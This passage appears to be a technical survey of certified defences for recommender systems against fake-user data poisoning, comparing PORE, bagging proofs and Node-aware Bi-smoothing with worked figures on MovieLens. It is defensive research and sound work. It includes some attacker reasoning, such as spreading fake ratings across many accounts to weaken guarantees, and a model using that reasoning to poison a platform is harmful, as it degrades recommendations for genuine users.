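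PORE extends an earlier proof for classifiers. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) studied bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the training data and has them vote on the label. They proved that the winning label stays the same if its lead over the runner-up is large enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 60,000 training images, they certified correct labels for 91.1% of test images even if an attacker arbitrarily changed, deleted or added 100 training images.

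To compare bagging with PORE, Jia and colleagues treat each user as a test image and each item as a label. For each item in I_u, the bagging proof gives the number of fake users the item can withstand against its strongest rival. The certified r is the number of items that can withstand e fake users, capped at N.

If an attacker can only add training examples, bagging requires a lead greater than (1 + e/n)^s − 1. For one fake user on MovieLens-100k this is 0.236, which no item can reach because item probabilities cannot exceed s/n = 0.212. Changing the dataset or sample size does not help, because (1 + 1/n)^s − 1 is greater than s/n whenever s is at least 2. In digit recognition a label's probability can approach 1, so the requirement is easy to meet.

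This explains why bagging certified nothing against a single fake user when Jia and colleagues tried it on MovieLens-10M. They used the more general version of the bagging theorem, which also covers attackers who alter existing examples and requires a still larger lead (0.382 in the example above).

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a later proof for classifiers that is closer to PORE's way of sampling because it covers samples drawn without replacement. It also shows that the required lead shrinks if the attacker can only add examples. The printed formula for sampling without replacement inverts one ratio and would certify too much. The paper's general theorem requires a lead of 1/q − 1, or 0.269 for one fake user on MovieLens-100k, so it fails here too.

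PORE's advantage comes partly from considering rivals jointly, which is the explanation Jia and colleagues give, and partly from counting fewer spoiled models. The classifier proofs assume that every spoiled model votes for the rival, whereas PORE counts only the spoiled models that have user u in their sample. This difference alone cuts the required lead from 0.269 to 0.057. The next table separates the two improvements, using the same best case as before.

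| Proof | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 4 | e = 5 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PORE's σ, but one rival at a time | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PORE's full condition | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Counting only the models that can vote for u raises the certificate above zero, and the joint bound accounts for most of the further improvement. Without the joint bound, three fake users would be enough to remove every guarantee.

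### Giving each model more votes

Jia and colleagues tried different values of N′. Without an attack, accuracy was similar for all of them. Under attack, a smaller N′ gave lower certified values against very few fake users, but it took more fake users to bring those values to zero. The best case on MovieLens-100k shows the same pattern.

| N′ | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 4 | e = 5 | Last e with any guarantee |
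|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With N′ = 1, each model can vote for only one of the ten films on the list. With N′ = 10, every model can vote for all ten, so each film can have the maximum item probability of 0.212. That is more than σ for two fake users, so all ten films are safe.

But a spoiled model can also vote for ten rival items at once, so the joint bound no longer helps. The guarantee then depends only on whether most of the user's models are clean. At least one of three fake users appears in 50.8% of the samples that include a given user, so the attacker controls most of that user's models and no item is guaranteed to stay on the list.

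The default of N′ = 1 therefore keeps some guarantee against a larger number of fake users. A platform that expected at most two fake users could certify more items with N′ = 10, but assuming so few is very restrictive for a dataset of 943 people.

### Sample size and list length

A larger sample is more likely to contain a fake user. In the best case, this makes large samples worse for every number of fake users, as the next table shows for MovieLens-100k with N = 10 and N′ = 1.

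| s | e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 5 | e = 10 | Last e with any guarantee | Votes per user with T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 10,600 |
| 200 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 21,200 |
| 300 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 31,800 |

In experiments, Jia and colleagues found that certified values fall faster with a larger s, as the formula implies, but are higher when there are few fake users. The higher values must come from the votes, because the best case already assumes perfect agreement and no sampling error. A larger s gives each user more votes for the same number of models, which tightens the confidence bounds. Models trained on more people probably also agree more often, so the votes concentrate on fewer films.

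PORE can certify something only if w is greater than 1/(N + 1). Since w is roughly (1 − s/n)^e, PORE can withstand at most about ln(N + 1) × n/s fake users. As a fraction of genuine users, this limit is about ln(N + 1)/s, or 2.4/s for a list of ten. If s and N are fixed, the fraction stays about the same on larger platforms.

The percentage of fake users that PORE can withstand does not depend on the number of genuine users. If a platform grows a thousandfold and keeps the same sample size, PORE can withstand a thousand times as many fake users, but the same percentage. If the platform also increases the sample size, the percentage falls. On MovieLens-10M, where s = 5,000, PORE could guarantee robustness against at most 33 fake users, or 0.046% of the population, even with perfect agreement and unlimited computation.

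To get any guarantee against 1% fake users, a platform must train each base recommender on at most about 240 users, even if it has millions. For MovieLens-1M, the exact limit is 238, less than half the default sample size. Jia and colleagues say that certifying against a large share of fake users, such as 49%, is still an open challenge. At 49%, each sample could contain at most four users, which is hardly enough to train a recommender.

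An attacker needs more rival items to push every protected item off a longer list. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200 and N′ = 1, the best-case limit is two fake users for a list of one item, seven for five items, ten for ten items and twelve for twenty. Jia and colleagues also found in their experiments that certified precision fell faster for shorter lists, although those lists had higher precision without an attack. Certified recall rose with the list length N, since a longer list has room for more of the films a user has rated.

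### How close real votes come to the limit

In the best case, a handful of protected films receive every vote. Real votes are more spread out, and many go to films outside the held-out set. Against three fake users on MovieLens-100k, PORE can guarantee even one film only if that film has more than 10.3% of the user's votes. This threshold applies when at least ten rivals have no votes and no other film outside the held-out set is ahead of them. If ten rivals share all the remaining votes equally, the film needs 18.5%.

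*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* reran PORE on MovieLens-100k and reported a certified precision of 0.203 with no fake users, 0.056 with three, 0.038 with five and 0.015 with ten. In lists of ten films, PORE recommended about two held-out films per user without an attack. It could guarantee an average of 0.56 held-out films per user with three fake users, 0.38 with five and 0.15 with ten.

With samples of 200 users, the theorem could guarantee at most five films per user against three fake users, three against five and one against ten. Those limits assume that the models already agree on the protected films. Here the certificate protects held-out films, and only two per user were on the list before the attack. It is fairer to compare the guarantees with the original precision of 0.203. PORE could guarantee 28% of that precision against three fake users, 19% against five and 7% against ten.

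### Where the proof gives too little credit

A real attack would probably do less damage than the certificate allows for, partly because the proof uses no information about the base algorithm. It assumes that one fake user completely controls every model whose sample includes them. An item-based recommender trained on 200 people does not give one user that much control. If 20 people in the sample rated at least one of two films and 10 of them rated both, the films' Jaccard similarity is 0.50. A fake user who rates both raises it to 0.52, and one who rates only one lowers it to 0.48. Fake ratings matter more for films with few raters, but most models would change only some of their votes.

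Removing this pessimism requires facts about the base algorithm. In the bagging paper, Jia and colleagues proved that their threshold is the best possible if the base algorithm can be anything. The same reasoning applies to PORE when N′ = 1. A base algorithm could work normally on genuine users but treat a fake user's ratings as instructions about which films to recommend. An attacker could then divide the spoiled votes among exactly the rivals that need them, which would make the joint bound exact. Jia and colleagues suggest that one way to get a larger r is to use knowledge of a specific base algorithm.

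PORE also certifies each user separately, so the published averages are taken over each user's worst case. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how many of a classifier's predictions a single attack can change at once. This can give a stronger guarantee when the attacker has to choose which training examples to corrupt and each choice affects only some of the models. PORE's attacker has no such choice, because every fake user is equally likely to end up in any sample. A single attack may still be unable to harm all users equally, but proving that would again require knowledge of the base algorithm.

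The proof also assumes that a fake user who rates one film does as much harm as one who rates all 1,682. PORE samples whole users, so either one spoils every sample that includes them. As *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* points out, PORE therefore cannot benefit from a limit on the number of ratings per fake user.

Sampling error is the only source of looseness that more computation can reduce. With T = 100,000 on MovieLens-100k, it would not lower any of the best-case figures for s = 200 and N′ = 1. In the example with ten films that share the votes equally, it would reduce the number of certified films by about one, whether there are one or two fake users. On MovieLens-10M, sampling error is the main problem, but no number of models could raise the limit of 33 fake users, because that limit depends only on n, s, N and N′.

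## Tighter certificates when each fake user can rate only a few items

PORE samples whole users, so limiting how many films each fake user can rate does not strengthen its certificates. In December 2023, Yuni Lai, Yulin Zhu, Bailin Pan and Kai Zhou of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University posted *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, which does make use of such a limit. Their method randomly deletes individual ratings as well as whole users, so a fake user with only a few ratings may lose all of them and have no influence on the model.

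### Deleting users and ratings at random

Lai's group treats the rating matrix as a graph, with a node for each user and each film and an edge for each rating. They developed the method mainly for models that classify the nodes of a graph, where an attacker can inject new nodes and connect them to existing ones. In a recommender system, the injected nodes are the fake users. The procedure has five steps:

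1. Delete each user, along with all their ratings, with probability p_n.
2. Delete each remaining rating with probability p_e.
3. Train a base recommender on what is left.
4. For each user who still has a rating, give one vote to each of the N′ items that this recommender ranks highest.
5. Repeat many times, then show each user the N items with the most votes.

A base recommender that sees only some of a user's ratings may vote for films the user has already rated. A platform can discard those votes without weakening the proof, because the attacker cannot change a genuine user's row.

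### How often every fake rating disappears

Let b be the rating cap, the largest number of items that each fake user can rate. A fake user has no influence on a sample if step 1 deletes the account, which happens with probability p_n. If the account survives, step 2 may still delete all b of its ratings, which adds (1 − p_n) × p_e^b. All deletions are independent, so the overlap probability for e fake users is

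q = (p_n + (1 − p_n) × p_e^b)^e.

A fake user who rates fewer than b items is even more likely to lose all of them, so the formula covers that case too.

Suppose there are ten fake users and both deletion probabilities are 0.8. Without a cap, the second term is zero and q is 0.8^10, or 0.107. A cap of ten ratings per user raises q to 0.140, and a cap of five raises it to 0.236.

Deleting only ratings (p_n = 0) would work much worse, because a sample would be clean only if the method deleted every fake rating separately. For ten fake users with ten ratings each, the probability of this is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. When Lai's group deleted only edges in node classification, they could not certify any prediction against three injected nodes with five edges each.

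### The condition for keeping r items

The rest of the proof follows PORE's. Let p_0 be the probability that user u has no ratings left in a sample. If u has d ratings in the training data, then

p_0 = p_n + (1 − p_n) × p_e^d.

A fraction (1 − q) × (1 − p_0) of all samples contain both user u and at least one fake rating. In the worst case, the models trained on these samples never vote for a protected item and give all their votes to its rivals. At least r protected items therefore stay on the list if, for some c from 1 to N − r + 1,

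q × p_r > (q × P_c + N′ × (1 − q) × (1 − p_0)) / c.

Here p_r is the item probability of the r-th strongest protected item, and P_c is the sum of the item probabilities of the c weakest among the N − r + 1 strongest rivals. As in PORE, the calculation uses confidence bounds instead of exact probabilities.

If p_e = 0, the method deletes only whole users, so q = p_n^e and p_0 = p_n. The condition then has the same form as PORE's joint bound with s/n = 1 − p_n, apart from small differences because PORE fixes the number of users in each sample. The cap b no longer appears, so any improvement in the proof over PORE must come from deleting individual ratings, which helps only if fake users have few ratings.

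The condition above follows from a bound derived in the proof, but the printed theorem leaves out the q in front of P_c. The printed version is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary and can miss items that the proof would certify. Suppose ten rivals share 25% of a user's votes, there are ten fake users, and b = 10. With both deletion probabilities at 0.8 and N′ = 1, the proof certifies a protected film that has more than 64% of the votes. The printed version requires 79%, which is impossible because only 75% are left. If the experiments used the printed version, the published results for bi-smoothing are somewhat lower than they could be.

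The theorem also lacks PORE's separate limit on how many votes a single rival can gain. This makes no difference when N′ = 1, but when N′ = 10 the theorem allows one rival to gain ten votes from each spoiled model, even though a model can vote for an item only once.

For general graphs, Lai's group also assumes that the attacker at most doubles the number of edges at any existing node. They repeat this assumption for recommenders in their appendix, but the proof works without it because fake users cannot add ratings to a genuine user's row.

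### How much a cap can add

In the best case, the protected films share all of a user's votes equally and no rival has any. The condition then simplifies to r < (N + 1) × q. The table shows how many of ten recommendations the proof could certify in this case, with both deletion probabilities at 0.8 and N′ = 1. These numbers are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

| Rating cap (b) | e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 5 | e = 10 | Last e with any guarantee |
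|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 58 |

Capping each fake user at ten ratings lets the proof certify one more film against one, three or five fake users, and no more against ten. The gain is large only for very low caps, though it can also be larger when the votes are more spread out. If ten protected films share the votes equally and there are three fake users, the proof certifies one film without a cap, two with a cap of ten and five with a cap of five.

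The cap applies to each account, so an attacker can get around it by registering more accounts. For a fixed number of fake ratings, the guarantee is weakest when the attacker spreads them over as many accounts as possible. With 50 fake ratings in total, q is 0.374 for five accounts of ten ratings each, 0.236 for ten accounts of five, and 0.130 for fifty accounts of one.

### The genuine ratings that disappear too

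Random deletion removes genuine ratings as well as fake ones. With both deletion probabilities at 0.8, only 4% of genuine ratings remain in a sample. The next table compares this with other ways of deleting data from MovieLens-100k, assuming that 85% of the ratings are available for training. It gives averages per sample. The votes are for a user with 90 training ratings when T = 100,000 and N′ = 1.

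| What the method deletes | Users left | Ratings left | Votes for the user | q for e = 10, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 189 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 0.107 |
| 80% of users, then 80% of ratings | 189 | 3,400 | 20,000 | 0.140 |
| 96% of users | 38 | 3,400 | 4,000 | 0.665 |
| 96% of ratings | up to 943 | 3,400 | 97,500 | 0.017 |

Bi-smoothing raises q from 0.107 to 0.140 compared with deleting 80% of users, but it leaves each base recommender with a fifth as much data. Deleting 96% of users leaves the same amount of data as bi-smoothing and raises q to 0.665.

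In general, for a fixed share of remaining genuine ratings, q is highest when the method deletes only whole users. All of a fake user's ratings then disappear together, whereas if the method deletes ratings separately, a single surviving fake rating spoils the sample.

Deleting individual ratings can still help because it leaves more users in each sample. In the table, bi-smoothing gives each user five times as many votes as deleting 96% of users, which makes the confidence bounds tighter. A recommender may also learn more from 189 users with 18 ratings each than from 38 users with 90 each. If so, the base recommenders will agree more often, and the certificate may be stronger despite the lower q. Whether this happens depends on how well the base algorithm copes with missing data, so it can't be derived from the theorem.

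### The measured comparison with PORE

Lai's group compared the two methods on MovieLens-100k, using the item-based recommender SAR, lists of ten films and 100,000 samples. They trained on 85% of each user's ratings and set b = 10 for bi-smoothing. The last two columns give certified precision as the average number of held-out films per list.

| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, bi-smoothing | Films per list, PORE | Films per list, bi-smoothing |
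|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Without an attack, PORE's precision is lower here than in the tests by Jia and colleagues, mainly because of the different data split.

Against three fake users, bi-smoothing guarantees 45% more held-out films than PORE, but this is only one extra film for every four users. Against ten, it guarantees about one extra film for every 33 users. Certified recall rises from 0.050 with PORE to 0.074 with bi-smoothing against three fake users, and from 0.018 to 0.021 against ten.

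Lai's group also summarises each method by its average certifiable radius. In classification, this is the average number of injected nodes that a correct prediction can withstand, with incorrect predictions counted as zero. For recommenders, they replace certified accuracy with certified precision. If ξ(e) is the certified precision against e fake users, the average certifiable radius is

Σ e × (ξ(e) − ξ(e + 1)) = ξ(1) + ξ(2) + ξ(3) + …

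The result is 0.427 for PORE and 0.617 for bi-smoothing, which is 44% higher. These numbers are low partly because about eight of the ten films on a list are not held-out films and count as zero. For the held-out films on the list, the average is about 2.1 fake users with PORE and 3.0 with bi-smoothing.

However, bi-smoothing's higher figures are for a much weaker attacker. They hold only if each fake user rates at most ten films, whereas PORE's hold even if every fake user rates all 1,682. Under the ten-film limit, three fake users can submit at most 30 ratings, compared with about 85,000 genuine ones in the training data.

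The results table also omits the deletion probabilities for bi-smoothing and the sample size for PORE, so readers can't tell from it how much data each base recommender had, or how much of the improvement came from a higher q rather than from better agreement among the models.

### Whether ten ratings is a realistic limit

The argument for capping each fake user's ratings is that attackers want to avoid detection. Many attacks on graphs give each injected node no more edges than the average existing node, and some inject a single node with a single edge. Fang, Huang and their colleagues likewise limited how many items each fake user rated in their attacks on recommenders.

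This argument supports a low cap in the graphs that Lai's group used for node classification. The average node in one of them, Cora-ML, has 5.68 edges, so a cap of five is close to normal behaviour. On MovieLens-100k, however, the average user has rated 106 films, so a fake user could stay close to normal behaviour and still submit ten times as many ratings as the experiment allowed.

With a cap of 106, bi-smoothing at p_e = 0.8 would gain almost nothing, because the probability of deleting all 106 ratings is less than one in ten billion. Deleting more ratings could compensate, but genuine users would lose ratings too. Even with a cap of 90, matching the q for b = 10 would require deleting about 97.6% of ratings. A genuine user with 90 training ratings would then keep about two of them in each sample that includes the user.

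A platform could enforce a cap instead of assuming one, by training on at most ten ratings from each account. Applying this rule to every user in MovieLens-100k would discard almost 90% of the training data. The platform could apply the rule only to new accounts, but the recommender would then learn less from genuine newcomers.

If fake users can rate more items than assumed, the platform still has some protection. It can recalculate r with a higher cap, because the same votes give a certificate for any combination of e and b. No matter how many ratings a fake user submits, q cannot fall below p_n^e, because the method still deletes whole accounts.

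### Later certificates for injected nodes

Bi-smoothing, like PORE, certifies each user separately. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, used the same random deletions and the same kind of cap to certify many nodes at once. An attacker who injects e nodes with up to b edges each has at most e × b edges to distribute and may not be able to reach every target, so the researchers calculated the largest number of predictions that any single attack could change.

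The exact calculation is NP-hard, so a linear program replaces it, which may overestimate the damage but never underestimates it. On Citeseer, a graph of 3,327 nodes, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the share of target nodes with a guarantee rose from 0% to 81.2%. The calculation took less than a minute.

This result applies to attacks on an already trained graph neural network that uses only information from nearby nodes. An injected node can therefore influence only the nodes within a few edges of it. Fake ratings in the training data, however, can change the model, and could then affect the recommendations of users who have no films in common with the fake accounts.

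The same idea may still work for an item-based recommender. With Jaccard similarity, fake ratings of ten films change only the similarities that involve those films. A user who has rated none of the ten gets the same scores as before for all other films. But an attacker would probably choose popular films, which would leave few such users.

Lai's PhD thesis, *Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2025), gives the same recommender theorem and MovieLens results without extending them. Other recent work has focused on classifiers. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents two methods and compares them with bi-smoothing on node classification, with b = 5. One of the two achieved higher certified accuracy than bi-smoothing, even though its guarantee allows each injected node an unlimited number of edges. There may therefore be ways to improve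 on PORE other than capping ratings, but these experiments did not include recommenders.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives a general method for deriving certificates for classifiers when the defender combines several kinds of randomisation and the attacker faces several limits at once. Bi-smoothing already combines two kinds of deletion with a limit on each injected node, but the paper overlooks it when describing existing poisoning certificates as limited to methods such as simple bagging and label flipping.

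## What the guarantee leaves open: promoting one item and data already poisoned

PORE and bi-smoothing both limit how many items an attacker can push off a user's list, but a seller who buys fake accounts usually wants to get one product onto the list instead. Both methods also compute their guarantees from a rating matrix without fake users, and a platform can rarely be sure that its matrix has none.

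### Keeping one film off a list

Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, but their theorem already gives a weak certificate against them. The theorem works for any set of items, so the set can be every item except the one the attacker wants to promote. If items from this set provably fill all N places on the list, the promoted item cannot appear there.

With r = N, the target is the only rival, and the condition becomes

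p_N > p_t + σ.

Here p_N is the N-th highest item probability among the other items, p_t is the target's item probability before the attack, and σ is the allowance for spoiled votes. To keep a film off a list of ten, ten other films must each have an item probability more than σ above that film's. This follows directly from the theorem, but nobody seems to have published it as a certificate for recommenders.

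The joint bound does not help when the attacker promotes only one item, because the attacker can give that item all the spoiled votes instead of dividing them among several.

On MovieLens-100k with s = 200 and the default N′ = 1, the certificate is impossible. A single fake user gives σ = 0.057, but if ten films split all of a user's votes equally, each has an item probability of only 0.021. With N′ = 10, each of the ten can reach 0.212, which is enough against one or two fake users (σ = 0.129 for two) but not three (σ = 0.219).

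The next table gives the required lead as a share of the user's models, which are the base recommenders whose samples include that user. It assumes N′ = 10 and ignores sampling error.

| Dataset | Fake users | Lead over the target that ten films need |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, s = 200 | 1 | 27% |
| | 2 | 61% |
| | 3 | 103% (impossible) |
| MovieLens-1M, s = 500 | 1 | 9% |
| | 3 | 30% |
| | 6 | 68% |
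| | 8 | 99% |

For example, if 5% of a MovieLens-100k user's models vote for the target film, ten other films each need votes from more than 32% of those models to keep it out of the user's recommendations despite one fake user.

In the best case, the guarantee on MovieLens-1M holds against eight fake users, more than the three and six that Mao and colleagues used in their promotion attacks on that dataset. But for it to hold against six, ten films would each need votes from 68% of the user's models, even if the target film had no votes. Whether real models agree that closely is unknown.

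In the best case, guaranteeing that a target item stays out of a user's recommendations requires more than half of that user's models to be clean, while an untargeted guarantee for one film in a list of ten requires only one in eleven. To keep the target out with 1% fake users, a platform would have to train each model on about 69 users or fewer, compared with about 240 for the untargeted guarantee.

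Targets with few votes are the easiest to keep out. Jia and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds if fake users rate new items, so the target can be a product that no genuine user has rated. Such a product has an item probability of zero before the attack. The film in eleventh place is the hardest to keep out. Doing so requires the same lead as certifying that all ten films on the list will stay.

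*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* also certifies only against untargeted attacks. Its printed theorem lacks PORE's separate limit for a single rival, so with N′ = 10 and deletion probabilities of 0.8, it could not certify against even one fake user. Adding that limit would raise the maximum to three fake users, with or without a cap of ten ratings each, and to four with a cap of five.

The closest published guarantees are for search engines. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defines certified top-K robustness, under which an attacker who substitutes words within a limit cannot move any document from below the top K into it. *RobustMask* (2025) builds on this definition. In both papers the attacker edits documents that a trained model then ranks, so neither covers poisoned training data.

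### From one user to the whole platform

The condition above also gives the platform-wide limit that Jia and colleagues call for. Among genuine users, the target film can reach only those for whom the condition fails, so the limit is the number of such users. It cannot be lower than the number who would see the film without an attack.

If the platform names the target in advance, PORE's confidence bounds are sufficient unchanged. Covering every film an attacker might choose requires both an upper and a lower bound for each film. This halves the error allowed for each bound, which makes little difference.

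Counting users one at a time may overestimate the damage. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their collective certificate for bagging by using an integer program. Each training example has a variable that marks whether the attacker corrupts it, and the program finds the set of corrupted examples that changes the most predictions. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so they also split the predictions into small groups and add up the worst case for each. This gives a looser but valid limit on the damage, and the computation time grows in proportion to the number of predictions.

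A similar program could count the users who see a promoted film. But the platform would have to replace PORE's random samples with a fixed rule for which accounts train which models, so that the attacker would have to choose which users to reach.

### Protecting one film from demotion

A rival may instead want to remove one film from people's lists. PORE protects much better against this, because the attacker has to lift ten other films above that one, and the joint bound applies again.

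The certificate follows from applying the theorem with r = 1 to a set that contains only the film to protect. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200 and N′ = 1, a film is safe from one fake user if it has more than 11.5% of the user's votes, regardless of how the other votes are distributed. The threshold rises to 14.6% for two fake users and 18.5% for three. A user's clear favourites could pass this test, but ten films with 10% of the votes each would all fail it.

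### The matrix a platform actually has

Jia and colleagues state that their algorithm for computing r requires a clean rating matrix. A platform that has operated for years probably has some fake users already. If it runs the algorithm on that data, the resulting guarantee covers only fake users added later. A film that the existing fake users have already pushed onto the recommendation list would count as one of the items to protect.

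The problem is less serious if the certificate protects held-out items. The platform can then measure how many relevant films its current lists contain, and r is the minimum number that would remain after a further attack. The average would include the fake accounts' own lists, but ten fake accounts among 943 could change certified precision by only about 0.01.

A platform needs a different guarantee to find out how far an earlier attack has already changed its lists. It has the poisoned matrix, and removing up to e unknown rows would give the clean one. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) treat removal and replacement of training data as separate problems in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They study removal mainly because people have a legal right to get their data deleted, but the same question arises when the data come from an attacker.

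### Certifying against rows to remove

PORE's vote count can also give a removal certificate. Suppose up to e of a platform's 943 accounts are fake. The models trained without any fake accounts would vote the same way on the clean matrix. The platform cannot identify these models, but it can calculate what share of the models they make up.

Let p′_i be the item probability on the matrix the platform has, and p_i the unknown probability on the clean one. As before, q is the probability that a sample contains no fake user, and g is the probability that it contains both user u and a fake user. At one extreme, all the spoiled models vote for item i, and at the other, none do. Therefore

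(p′_i − g)/q ≤ p_i ≤ p′_i/q.

Item i would outrank item j on the clean matrix if p′_i > p′_j + g. A certificate against added rows requires a lead of σ = g/q, which is larger than g and grows without limit as q falls, but g cannot exceed s divided by the number of accounts, which is 0.212 here.

The next table compares the two certificates for ten films that share all of a user's votes equally, with s = 200 and N′ = 1. For fake users already in the data, the last column gives the number of films on the current list that would also be on the clean list.

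| Fake users | Lead needed, added later | Lead needed, already present | Films certified, added later | Films certified, already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.080 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.108 | 0 | 5 |

With two fake accounts in the data, 38% of the user's models are spoiled. A film with 10% of the votes could lose its place on the clean list only if all its votes came from spoiled models. Spoiled models can account for all the votes of at most three such films, so at least seven would remain.

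Removal is easier to certify because the attacker has already acted and the platform can see the resulting votes. There are about 139 million ways to remove three accounts from 943, but a single new account can rate 1,682 films in about 10^1309 ways. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that bounds for neural networks can also be considerably tighter for removal because fewer datasets are possible.

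Classifiers already have certificates of this kind. Jia and colleagues' paper on bagging gives separate formulas for inserted and deleted training examples. With 60,000 examples, samples of 100 and a lead of 0.5 over the runner-up, the winning label stays the same after up to 243 insertions or 414 deletions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the total number of insertions and deletions separating two datasets. Its certificate therefore works the same way whether the defender has the clean dataset or the poisoned one.

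A platform that records which accounts were in each sample can do better than the worst-case formula. It can see what PORE would recommend without a suspicious account, with no retraining, by counting only the votes from samples that exclude that account, about 79% of the total.

The same method works for groups of accounts, but the number of groups grows quickly. The method is more practical if the platform trusts most of its users. In their 2020 framework for classifiers, Chen and colleagues consider a defender who knows that part of the training data is clean. If any three of 50 recent accounts might be fake, there are only 19,600 groups to check, though the confidence bounds would have to account for that many checks.

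An attacker who stays within the budget e cannot make a removal certificate false, apart from the small chance of sampling error. But the attacker can make r smaller, because fake votes reduce the leads of the films that the user should see. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in classifiers that calculate their guarantees from possibly corrupted data. An attacker cannot make such a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, but may be able to lower its confidence in chosen predictions.

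### Stable recommendations and good ones

Balcan and colleagues point out that a classifier could earn a perfect stability certificate by ignoring its training data and always giving the same answer. Their own classifiers guarantee that a label is correct, not just stable, provided that the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated fraction of the data and that the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner considers.

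A recommender could do the same by showing everyone the same ten films, if the certificate protects the clean list and not held-out films.

Balcan and colleagues mention recommendation engines as a reason to want guarantees of correctness, since a company has an incentive to promote its own product or harm a competitor's. Their method does not apply directly to recommender systems, because it assumes that each example has one correct label, while many lists of recommendations might suit the same user.

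### Users without a guarantee

Published averages can hide many users with r = 0. When *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* tested PORE on MovieLens-100k against three fake users, PORE certified an average of 0.56 films per list. Since r is a whole number, at least 44% of users had no guarantee. That minimum rises to 62% against five fake users and 85% against ten. For bi-smoothing, with its cap of ten ratings per fake user, the corresponding minimums are 19%, 47% and 82%.

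A similar problem arises with image classifiers, which researchers often compare by average certified radius, the average amount of change to an image that a classifier provably withstands. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, achieved the best score on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full data distribution. They recommend that the field stop using this average. For recommenders, the simplest remedy is to publish how many users have each value of r.

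People who join after the calculation have no certificate either, and they weaken everyone else's. The theorem treats genuine and fake newcomers the same, so each new account uses up part of the budget e. On MovieLens-100k with the default settings, ten genuine newcomers and one fake user would void every guarantee. This also limits what a platform can gain by certifying a small matrix of verified users, because if it then trains on everyone, all the unverified accounts count towards e.

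An attacker who takes over a genuine account can do more damage than one who registers a new account, because the takeover also removes honest ratings. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200 and N′ = 1, a film would need a lead of 0.090 to stay ahead of another if the attacker takes over an account, compared with 0.057 if the attacker adds one. PORE's certificate does not cover takeovers.

### Certified robustness and security

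Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. One objection is that a certificate does not show whether an attack has already happened. They also say that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create expectations that are themselves a security risk.

Certified recommenders have all of these problems. The same votes produce the same r, whether they come from honest users or from an attack. The published figures for PORE and bi-smoothing assume different attackers, so it is hard for a platform to choose between them. A platform could also truthfully advertise certified recommendations even if most of its users had r = 0.

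A certificate can be useful without detecting attacks. If a platform has at most e fake users, a removal certificate limits how much they can have changed a recommendation list, whether or not they tried to.

This reply depends on e, and a certificate provides no way to check that number. If 100 fake users caused the models trained on MovieLens-100k to recommend the same promoted film, a calculation that assumed only three fake users (e = 3) would still certify that film's place on the list.

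The platform therefore needs another reason to believe that e is small, such as identity checks or a cost for opening an account. On MovieLens-100k with PORE's default settings, those measures would have to stop an attacker from obtaining eleven accounts or, with N′ = 10, a promoter from obtaining three.

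## Certificates from classification and what they would need to work for ranking

PORE trains thousands of models because it has to estimate small probabilities from random samples. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation, a defence for classifiers, avoids this. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number, sorts the training examples into k separate groups. One model trains on each group, and the k models vote on the label. An example's hash depends only on that example, so adding or deleting one example changes one group and at most one vote.

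A spoiled model can switch its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so the winner survives e insertions or deletions if its lead is greater than 2e. All the votes are counted, so there is no sampling error. But the same group of examples must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort them before training and fix the random seed.

In an experiment on MNIST, the training images were split into 1,200 groups of about 50, and one model was trained on each group. The models were right 77% of the time individually and 96% of the time when they voted. For half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct after up to 448 insertions or deletions of training images.

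### Hashing users instead of images

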